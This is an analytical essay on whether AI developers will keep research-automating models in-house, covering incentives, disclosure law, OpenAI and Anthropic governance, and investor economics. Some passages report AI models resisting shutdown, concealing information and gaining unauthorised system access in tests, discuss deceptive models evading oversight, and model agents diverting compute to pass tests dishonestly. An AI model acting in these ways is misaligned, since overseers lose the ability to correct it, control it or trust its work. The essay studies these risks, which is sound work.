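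Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities and from elsewhere. Of the 20 who clearly said what they expected developers to do with models capable of AI research, ten expected them to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that Meta would behave differently from OpenAI. Across all 25 interviews, 17 people expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use, presumably including some who expected only a partial shift.

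| Reason | Points towards | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Keeping | 12 |
| Computing is too scarce to do both | Keeping | 10 |
| Others could misuse or distil the model | Keeping | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investors | Selling | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Selling | 7 |

With only 20 answers, each one is worth five percentage points. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had written about self-improving AI, so the sample may lean towards people who take the subject seriously. Only seven worked at a leading developer at the time. The answers show what informed people found plausible, but none described a company's actual plan.

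Part of the forecast can already be checked. Field and colleagues defined the systems as ones that contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced models. Claude arguably met that definition by mid-2026, when it was writing most of Anthropic's new code, yet Anthropic was selling it to the public. This counts only modestly against the researchers who expected secrecy, because they may have had much stronger systems in mind.

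### Models used in-house before release

Developers routinely use their models before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects more recent cases from documents that developers published with their models. Anthropic let staff use several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, and more staff did so as time went on. It also made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before releasing it. OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

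Some models never reach the public. DeepMind, for example, described its language model Chinchilla in a 2022 paper but did not offer it to customers. Chinchilla was a research project whose results DeepMind published, so this isn't a case of a company hiding its best work.

Outsiders learn of most in-house use from a document published on the day of release, so a company that hid its best work would not appear on any such list. We can therefore say that early in-house use is common, but not how many strong models remain unreleased or how good they are.

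Holding a model back for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would cost a developer much more now that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. By the time the developer started selling its model, a better one could already be free, unless the makers of open-weight models depend on copying what others release.

### What pushes a developer to sell

The need for cash is the strongest pressure to sell. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that developers are less likely than people think to keep models secret, because they have to raise billions every year and show investors growing revenue.

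Anthropic could survive for a while without sales. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, notes that the interest on Anthropic's cash and short-term investments exceeded its operating loss for the first half of 2026. But its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. At that rate, the $131 billion it held at the end of June would last less than two years. The November share sale added to its reserves, and it would spend less on computing without customers to serve, but it would still owe money under computing contracts it can't cancel. OpenAI has less freedom to stop selling, since it expects to run a large cash deficit up to 2030 even with rapidly growing sales.

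Withholding a model would also reduce revenue quickly. Kedrosky reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Many could switch to a rival the same day it offered a better model.

Recruitment and publicity push the same way. Researchers often want outsiders to see their work, and Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. The interviewees also expected insiders to leak important results. Anthropic couldn't keep even its draft IPO prospectus confidential. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) described the draft on September 29, four weeks before the company published it. A leak revealing that a model existed might bring questions from investors and governments, but it would not give rivals the model, so the developer would keep most of its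 technical lead.

Government intervention came up in seven interviews, and one researcher at a leading developer thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. But intervention wouldn't necessarily lead to a public release, because a government might want the model for its own use.

Companies disclose more when they list on the stock market. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the passage Hobart quotes, AI models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to resist shutdown and conceal information. Listed companies in the United States must also publish accounts every quarter and must not mislead investors about anything important.

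Developers have no general duty to announce a product they haven't released. A developer that made billions from trading would have to show the income in its accounts, but one that used its best model for research would report only a larger research budget, which could equally mean that it was training a bigger model.

### Telling commercial secrecy from caution

A developer may hold a model back because it could help criminals or behave dangerously, or because selling it would help competitors. The developer can easily cite safety when its real concern is competition, and often both reasons apply. For example, distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the original's outputs, costs the developer money and can also produce a copy without the original's safeguards.

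Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for how a private developer would weigh a release:

```
U = π − χJ
```

Here π is the developer's profit from a release policy, J is the policy's expected total harm, and χ is the fraction of that harm the developer takes into account, either because it would have to pay for the harm or because it cares about it. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 billion more than withholding it and cause $20 billion more in expected harm. A developer that counts 10% of the harm subtracts $2 billion from the extra profit and releases the model, while one that counts 30% subtracts $6 billion and withholds it. Someone who counted all the harm would also withhold it, unless the release brought at least $15 billion of benefits to other people.

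Withholding a model is weak evidence of caution if selling it would have earned little. If selling it added only $1 billion in profit, even the developer that counts 10% of the harm would withhold it. An outsider should estimate the profit the developer gave up, minus whatever it gained by using the model in-house.

Commey also shows that withholding a model for sincere safety reasons can fail, because it delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, which uses assumed numbers, well-resourced attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 17 months. After one year, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and a defender about 50%. The best policy varies with the assumptions, and Commey's strictest option still lets selected customers use the model through the developer's servers.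 But a developer that cites safety should be able to explain whom it expects to delay, and for how long.

Outsiders can look for several signs of the motive:

| What to observe | Suggests caution | Suggests commercial secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outsiders | Independent testers and defenders get the model early | Only business partners get it, or nobody |
| Condition for release | The developer names a test or safeguard in advance | It gives no condition, or keeps changing it |
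| Public information | It describes the model and the danger | It conceals that the model exists |
| Use inside the company | Limits match the stated danger | Staff and agents use the model without special limits |
| Timing | It releases the model once the safeguard works, even with a large lead | It waits until a rival is close |

Whether it makes sense to use a model in-house while calling it too dangerous to sell depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals would use the model to break into computers, the developer can let its own researchers use it without contradicting itself. If the worry is that the model might deceive the people in charge of it, keeping it in-house removes little of the danger. One of the two dangers that Stix and colleagues concentrate on is a deceptive model that does AI research and gains access to more resources without anyone noticing. If a developer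 said it was withholding a model because it might be deceptive, but let the model run much of its research, that explanation would be hard to believe.

The timing of a release can mislead observers about a developer's motives. A developer that releases a model just after a rival launches a similar one may care only about competition, but a cautious developer might do the same, because withholding the model protects fewer people once the rival's is available. A condition that the developer announced beforehand is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic attached such a condition to its pause on general releases, which is to last until its misuse filters improve.

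OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 showed several signs of caution. OpenAI announced the model, explained its fear of misuse, and published larger and larger versions over about nine months. A commercial motive is less likely because OpenAI had no product to protect then, although the announcement brought it much publicity.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

It is unsettled whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include their own use of it, and to some companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. But it exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before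 a product reaches the market or enters service.

Whether a model meets the "sole purpose" condition therefore depends largely on how the developer uses it. A model that does research but also drafts contracts for the legal department would have trouble meeting the condition. A model that only does AI research is harder to classify, because its work is research but the purpose is to build something to sell.

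Where the Act does apply, most of the information goes to regulators. The provider of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk must notify the European Commission and report serious incidents, but it need not publish everything it reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a developer that follows the code must consider it.

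California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their most advanced models. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller but very capable model could fall outside it.

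SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others. An investor or journalist can therefore read a company's policy on in-house models without learning whether the company has a model better than any it sells.

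## Check who is owed the profit and who controls the company

A developer may owe much of its income to people other than its shareholders, and its directors may be allowed to turn down profit. An analyst should read the developer's contracts and charter to find out who has a claim on its revenue or profit, what event would change that claim, and who may put the company's mission ahead of returns.

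Some claims on a company's money are paid before others. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of revenue and a $20 billion profit before paying a partner the 10% of revenue it promised. The partner takes $10 billion, half the profit. A shareholder who owns 27% of the company then has a claim on only $2.7 billion.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and business from its nonprofit into a new for-profit company, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a legal paper from Harvard, reports that investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower limits for later investors.

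OpenAI warned investors that they might lose their entire investment and would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". The company also said that its duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for 1% of all the profit the company will ever distribute. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, this investor can receive at most $1 billion.

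| Total profit distributed | Investor's return without a cap | Investor's return with the cap | Passed to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap is generous. An investor who makes 100 times their money in 20 years has earned 26% a year, well above the 15% in Peterson's harsher valuations. A 100-fold cap would hardly limit someone who invested at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, because they would reach it only if the company were worth about $85 trillion, roughly 70% of what the world produces in a year.

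A cap can also change which risks an investor wants the company to take. Suppose an investor is owed 1% of what the company distributes, up to $1 billion. The company can distribute $100 billion for certain, or gamble on an even chance of distributing $1 trillion or nothing. Without the cap, the investor expects $5 billion from the gamble and $1 billion from the safe plan, so they prefer the gamble. With the cap, the gamble's expected payout falls to $500 million, so they prefer the safe plan. But if the safe plan would distribute only $10 billion, it would pay the investor $100 million, and they would prefer the gamble even with the cap. The cap therefore encourages caution only when the safe plan would pay the investor close to the cap.

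The nonprofit has the opposite financial interest. It receives nothing from this investor's share under the safe plan and an expected $4.5 billion under the gamble. Its directors had a duty to the mission, but the cap gave the nonprofit, which was in charge of safety, a reason to want enormous profits.

### The AGI clause and the $100 billion test

Microsoft's first investment in 2019 came with a licence to sell some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it could then sell its best technology without Microsoft. Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration, and to gain most if OpenAI never achieved AGI.

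The charter's ambiguous definition of AGI was a poor test for settling such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the profit. The version Willison quotes mentions only the profit. The difference could matter because a company might earn $100 billion from advertising with a model that couldn't do most jobs.

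The test protected Microsoft from an early declaration. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have struggled to argue that its systems could soon generate $100 billion in profit. By the time OpenAI could make that argument, Microsoft could expect to receive its full capped return. OpenAI still gained from declaring AGI as early as the test allowed, while Microsoft gained from delay.

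A profit test also depends on competition. If several developers had models that could do most human work, they might undercut one another until none could make $100 billion. AGI would then exist by the charter's definition but not by the contract's, and Microsoft would keep its rights. The wording "able to generate" could also be disputed, since someone would have to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

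### The October 2025 agreement

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares. Microsoft received about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025).

The new contract reduced what Microsoft could lose if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Three other terms still depended on it:

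- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent expert panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so Microsoft had rights to the methods behind a model even if OpenAI kept the model from the public.

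An early declaration of AGI still favoured OpenAI, which would have kept more of its revenue and could have sold through other clouds. But OpenAI now needed the panel to agree before the declaration took effect. The announcement left out who would choose the experts and what evidence they would use. Microsoft stood to gain from delay, because the announced terms set no other end date for its share of OpenAI's revenue, even if AGI never came.

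Microsoft's ownership stake only partly reduced this conflict. Suppose the revenue share was worth $10 billion a year. If it ended and OpenAI distributed the saving to its shareholders, Microsoft would lose $10 billion as a partner and get back $2.7 billion as a shareholder, leaving it $7.3 billion worse off.

### The April 2026 amendment

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The capped revenue share that OpenAI pays until 2030 is now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

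Whether or when OpenAI declares AGI no longer affects these payments. Because they are capped, faster growth in OpenAI's revenue would bring Microsoft the money sooner without increasing the total. The terms Willison quotes don't cover the separate rights to research methods, so an analyst would need to read the contract to be sure that AGI changes nothing else.

| Terms | What AGI would end | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one, or none |
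|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | The same rights, once OpenAI's systems could make about $100 billion | OpenAI, though the test made this difficult | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | Revenue share, Azure's exclusive rights and research rights | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Neither the revenue share nor the licence for models and products | Neither | Neither |

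### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company after the 2025 change and had a right to more shares if the valuation reached a set level. Other investors and staff owned 47%. The 2026 funding rounds will have changed these percentages.

The Foundation's power is much greater than its stake. It appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions and any change to the company's public purpose. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if two thirds of their votes are in favor, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

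The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. On other matters, directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and the mission. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and Fried and Reiter note that directors could therefore give profit a third of the weight or less.

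These rules allow directors to sacrifice profit, and may require them to when safety is at stake, but few people could enforce the rules. The public cannot sue if the company neglects humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials will always have the will or resources.

The directors of the old nonprofit had even fewer legal duties to investors, yet they had to reverse their best-known decision. In November 2023 they fired Altman, apparently in part over safety. When an executive argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company collapse, one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Then 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days of the firing, the board agreed to take Altman back, and all but one of the directors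 who had removed him left.

Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that Altman selected the current board and that its members are "not really constrained any more" than their predecessors were in 2023 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, including under future directors. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The safety committee's chair must be someone who isn't on the company's board.

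### Whether OpenAI had to remove the cap

Investors pressed for ordinary shares. SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company with an uncapped one, according to reports that Fried and Reiter cite. Fortune reported that the 2025 agreement also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, argued that the change helps the mission because the Foundation's shares gain value as the company succeeds, and the Foundation can spend the money on philanthropy.

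OpenAI had raised billions under the cap, with Microsoft alone committing up to $13 billion. But OpenAI later projected a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. It probably couldn't have raised that much while capping investors' returns, unless the cap was very loose.

Whether the Foundation lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose all the investors' and employees' caps added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit received only what was left. If OpenAI eventually distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $260 billion from a 26% stake. The two arrangements would pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap and only $1.3 trillion from its shares. (These totals are invented, and the sums ignore any later change in the stake.)

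The new terms therefore provided more money for the mission if OpenAI was ordinarily successful, but less if it was extremely successful, which was the case the cap was meant for. OpenAI's founders had worried about a company capturing a large part of the world's income. Under the new terms, most of that income would go to shareholders.

Critics also worry that without a cap, employees and investors have more reason to resist a costly delay, because they gain from every further dollar of profit. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission at about the same time, though Fried thinks this will make little difference because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

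The Foundation's control survived mainly because of those two officials. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have made the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. OpenAI dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general, whose approval it needed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to ensure that the company would put safety first. A similar negotiation could later weaken the terms. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

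OpenAI probably needed ordinary shares to raise money on the scale it planned. Meeting investors' demands didn't require it to give up control over safety, and it has formally kept that control.

### Who owns Anthropic and who votes

Anthropic has been able to raise large sums with a mission body in place, partly because it separates ownership from votes more sharply than OpenAI does. It is also a public benefit corporation. It tells investors in its prospectus that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who buy the shares therefore accept that the company need not maximise profit.

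But the duty sets no minimum sacrifice, and Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore profit when safety is at stake. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and notes that the company doesn't intend to slow down at the frontier on its own. About a month later, Anthropic paused general releases of its new frontier models, so it was evidently willing to lose some sales.

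The company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
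| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google owned 13.4%. Neither can vote these shares on general matters. Both also have contracts with Anthropic, and a supplier's right to payment can give it influence that its shares don't.

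Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own 9% to 13% of the company, depending on which of the two share counts given earlier is used. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, but they would still keep control, because the single Class F share carries their 50.1% however few other shares they own.

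The prospectus warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The exception is when the founders can't reach a majority, because their share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

The founders' majority elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The trust has five seats, and its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October 2026 were a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

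Anthropic's trustees can advise the company and elect or remove the directors who supervise its managers, but they can't order it to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management.

Vacancies can weaken even this power. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, which left the board with six members. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's three directors could have voted together to stop something and still lost.

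A bare majority wasn't always enough either. Under an earlier charter, a confidential agreement could require some matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by certain investors, and four of seven directors is only 57%. The charter that loops examined no longer contained this rule, but an analyst should check for a similar one in any company whose safety depends on a board majority.

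Before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised on the trust's design, called this a failsafe that protects stockholders and said the required majority would rise over time. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

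Fried and Reiter see the same failsafe as an advantage. They argue that people who answer to nobody can harm both investors and their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that the company would stop selling ice cream in Israel, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever lost billions in market value, and then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. Trustees who know that stockholders can remove them should be less likely to overreach, but they may also give way when they are right.

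The failsafe seems to have changed with the share sale. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Employees who also own ordinary shares would lose money if the trust blocked a profitable product, although many of them may have joined Anthropic because of its mission.

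### Who could stop a dangerous release

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 billion, but the company's testers think it could cause a catastrophe. The managers want to release it anyway.

| Who might object | What they could do | Who could overrule or defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directors | Refuse, and ignore the $20 billion in doing so | The Foundation, by replacing them |
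| The Foundation's safety committee | Halt the release | Probably the Foundation's board, though the attorneys general could object |
| Anthropic's directors | Refuse by majority vote | The trust, by replacing the four directors it elects |
| Anthropic's trust | Replace those directors with others who would refuse | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Anthropic's founders | Refuse as managers, or vote against it as directors | A majority of the board |
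| Anthropic's public shareholders | Complain or sell their shares | The founders, in almost any vote |

On paper, OpenAI can stop a release more directly, because one committee can do it without removing anyone. But that committee's independence depends on people most of whom also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they would have to act through its directors, and replacing four of them takes longer than releasing a model.

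In either company, staff could defeat a legally valid decision by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Fried and Reiter think directors are less willing to stop a project because a rival might build the model instead. The company would then lose the profit, and the public might be no safer.

Public benefit status by itself wouldn't stop the release. It protects directors who turn down the $20 billion, because a Delaware court will accept their decision if they were well informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a reasonable person could have agreed. The same standard protects directors who weigh the danger and take the money. At OpenAI, the charter's safety rule gives directors less freedom to take it, but only if they accept that the danger is real.

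## Test whether investors restrain dangerous projects

Investors can restrain a developer by refusing to buy its shares or by demanding safer plans before they invest. They normally avoid companies that seem likely to lose their money. But they have less financial reason to avoid a company that might cause a catastrophe, because a large enough catastrophe would also destroy the value of anything else they could have bought.

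### Miller's argument

The economist James Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), considered a company whose attempt to build AGI could fail, make its investors rich, or destroy the value of money, for instance by exterminating humanity or ending scarcity. If money loses its value, what anyone owned makes no difference, so a self-interested investor should consider only how the shares will do if money still matters.

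An investor might choose between two plans that cost the same and each have a 10% chance of paying $100. The other 90% is ordinary failure under the first plan and a catastrophe that makes money worthless under the second. Both plans pay $10 on average. But an investor who counts only the outcomes in which money still has value would expect $10 from the first plan and $100 from the second, because the second plan's only such outcome is success.

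An investor who could earn $20 elsewhere would turn down the first plan and accept the second. The $20 would be worthless after a catastrophe too, so the investor loses nothing by giving it up in that case.

The effect is much smaller when catastrophe is less likely. This table keeps the 10% chance of success and replaces only part of the ordinary failure with catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of ordinary failure | Expected payoff if money still has value |
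|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | $10.00 |
| 1% | 89% | $10.10 |
| 10% | 80% | $11.11 |
| 25% | 65% | $13.33 |
| 90% | 0% | $100.00 |

According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Even if all of that danger came from one company's plan, it would raise the payoff by only 11% to 33%. Still, the danger makes the shares more attractive when it should make them less attractive. Miller concluded that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a "friendly" framework, one designed to keep an AGI safe for people. He acknowledged that the company might adopt such a framework if this made ordinary failure less likely.

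### Why one investor's refusal changes little

The comparison assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not this investor takes part. If refusing would certainly stop the dangerous plan, the investor would be choosing between a safe $20 and a 10% chance of $100. An investor who cares only about money does better by refusing if that has more than a 44% chance of stopping the plan. One who also wants to stay alive would refuse even if the chance were much lower.

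Miller's second argument is that for most investors this chance is close to zero. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, he imagined a mine that holds a valuable metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation (MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*). If one investor refuses to fund the digging, someone who doesn't believe in the monster will probably pay instead. If the company gives up, another will dig, and eventually some government will want the metal for its army. Since the investor faces the danger anyway, they may as well share in the profit.

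This reasoning applies to each investor separately. Together, investors could stop the project, but none gains by being the only one to refuse. The reasoning is weaker for very large investors, who can change a company's plans, though SoftBank reportedly used that power to press OpenAI to end its profit cap.

### Hanson's reply and the industry of 2026

In a reply printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic but called his assumptions extreme. Miller had imagined one publicly traded company developing the whole system at once and transforming the world overnight. Hanson expected many firms, each making a small part of the product and competing with several others to make that part. No single advance would then add much, so there would be time to react to a dangerous one.

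Miller conceded to MIRI that his analysis is worthless if an "intelligence explosion" is sufficiently unlikely. He used the term to mean an AGI improving its own code until, within days, it is far more intelligent than people. He thought there was a significant chance of this happening, though he agreed that past technologies gave little support for that view.

The AI industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Several developers compete, and none has kept a long lead. But the leading developers each train an entire general model, far more than the small part Hanson had in mind. They are also trying to automate their own research, which could cause the rapid self-improvement that Miller feared. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei takes this possibility seriously enough to propose that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days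 before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

Hanson also doubted that a listed company would attempt something so ambitious. Closely held American firms made 54.5% of business investment in 2007, and seemed to respond 3.5 times more strongly to new opportunities than listed firms did. In 83.2% of closely held firms, a controlling shareholder ran the business. Hanson argued that such an owner would probably consider outcomes in which money becomes worthless, whereas share prices don't reflect them. If listed companies neglected these outcomes, we might prefer closely held firms to do the research.

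Hanson was right about who would go first, since OpenAI and Anthropic both grew large on private money. Even as a listed company, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its founders can consider the risk of ending the world when they make decisions, as the controlling shareholder Hanson described would.

Founders can also believe that refusing would change nothing. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This resembles Miller's point about governments and the mine. But Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, so he doesn't accept Miller's conclusion that one participant's choice is irrelevant.

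### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic admits that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also says that its ability to measure whether models share its aims "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

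The filing describes most of these dangers as threats to the business. For example, Anthropic says an accident with any company's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Backlash and regulation can lower a share price only if the stock market still exists, so these warnings mostly concern the outcomes that Miller's investors care about.

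Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to people other than investors. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms such as workers losing their skills by relying on AI. American securities law requires a prospectus to inform investors, so the omission isn't a breach, but a regulator can't use the filing as an account of the danger to the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates the risks even to investors, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

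The filing does suggest one way investors could ignore a danger well short of extinction, even though money would keep its value. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, and shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders of a company worth $1.75 trillion can expect to lose at most $17.5 billion, so they would count less than a fifth of the harm.

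### A model of when market prices discipline AI

Hanson had wanted Miller to look for market failures in less extreme circumstances. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models such a case in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, many small firms use AI agents, and no single firm can remake the world.

Each firm owns some computing capacity, and its agent divides this between useful work and a task the owner didn't authorise, such as passing performance tests without writing good software. The owner knows that the agent has this motive but can't directly enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses how much to divert so as to maximise:

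```
J = m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

m = 1 − q + ρq
q = 1 − e^(−ξX)
```

Here A is the firm's capacity, b is the part the agent diverts, and Π is the profit from the rest. The second term is the agent's reward from diversion, which grows more slowly as b rises. ψ sets how much the agent cares about this reward, and b₀ sets how quickly its growth slows. As total diversion X rises, so does the probability q of an accident that leaves all firms with only a fraction ρ of their income. ξ sets how fast q rises with X, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep.

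Wages help restrain how much capacity the agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer useful AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Each agent values profit as well as its tests, so it then has a reason to divert less.

This discipline weakens when agents expect an accident. An accident would destroy profits, but an agent keeps its reward for passing a test, so the danger makes honest work less attractive by comparison. More diversion then raises the danger further.

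In one of Pinter's examples, an accident destroys 99% of income. With the same technology and the same motives for the agents, the economy can settle into diverting about 3% of capacity or about 87%. At 3%, the formula gives a 14% chance of an accident, and firms expect to keep about 86% of their profits. At 87%, an accident is almost certain and firms expect to keep about 2%, so the agents have little reason to do useful work. The same economy also has a balance at 35%, but small changes in expectations would push it away from that point.

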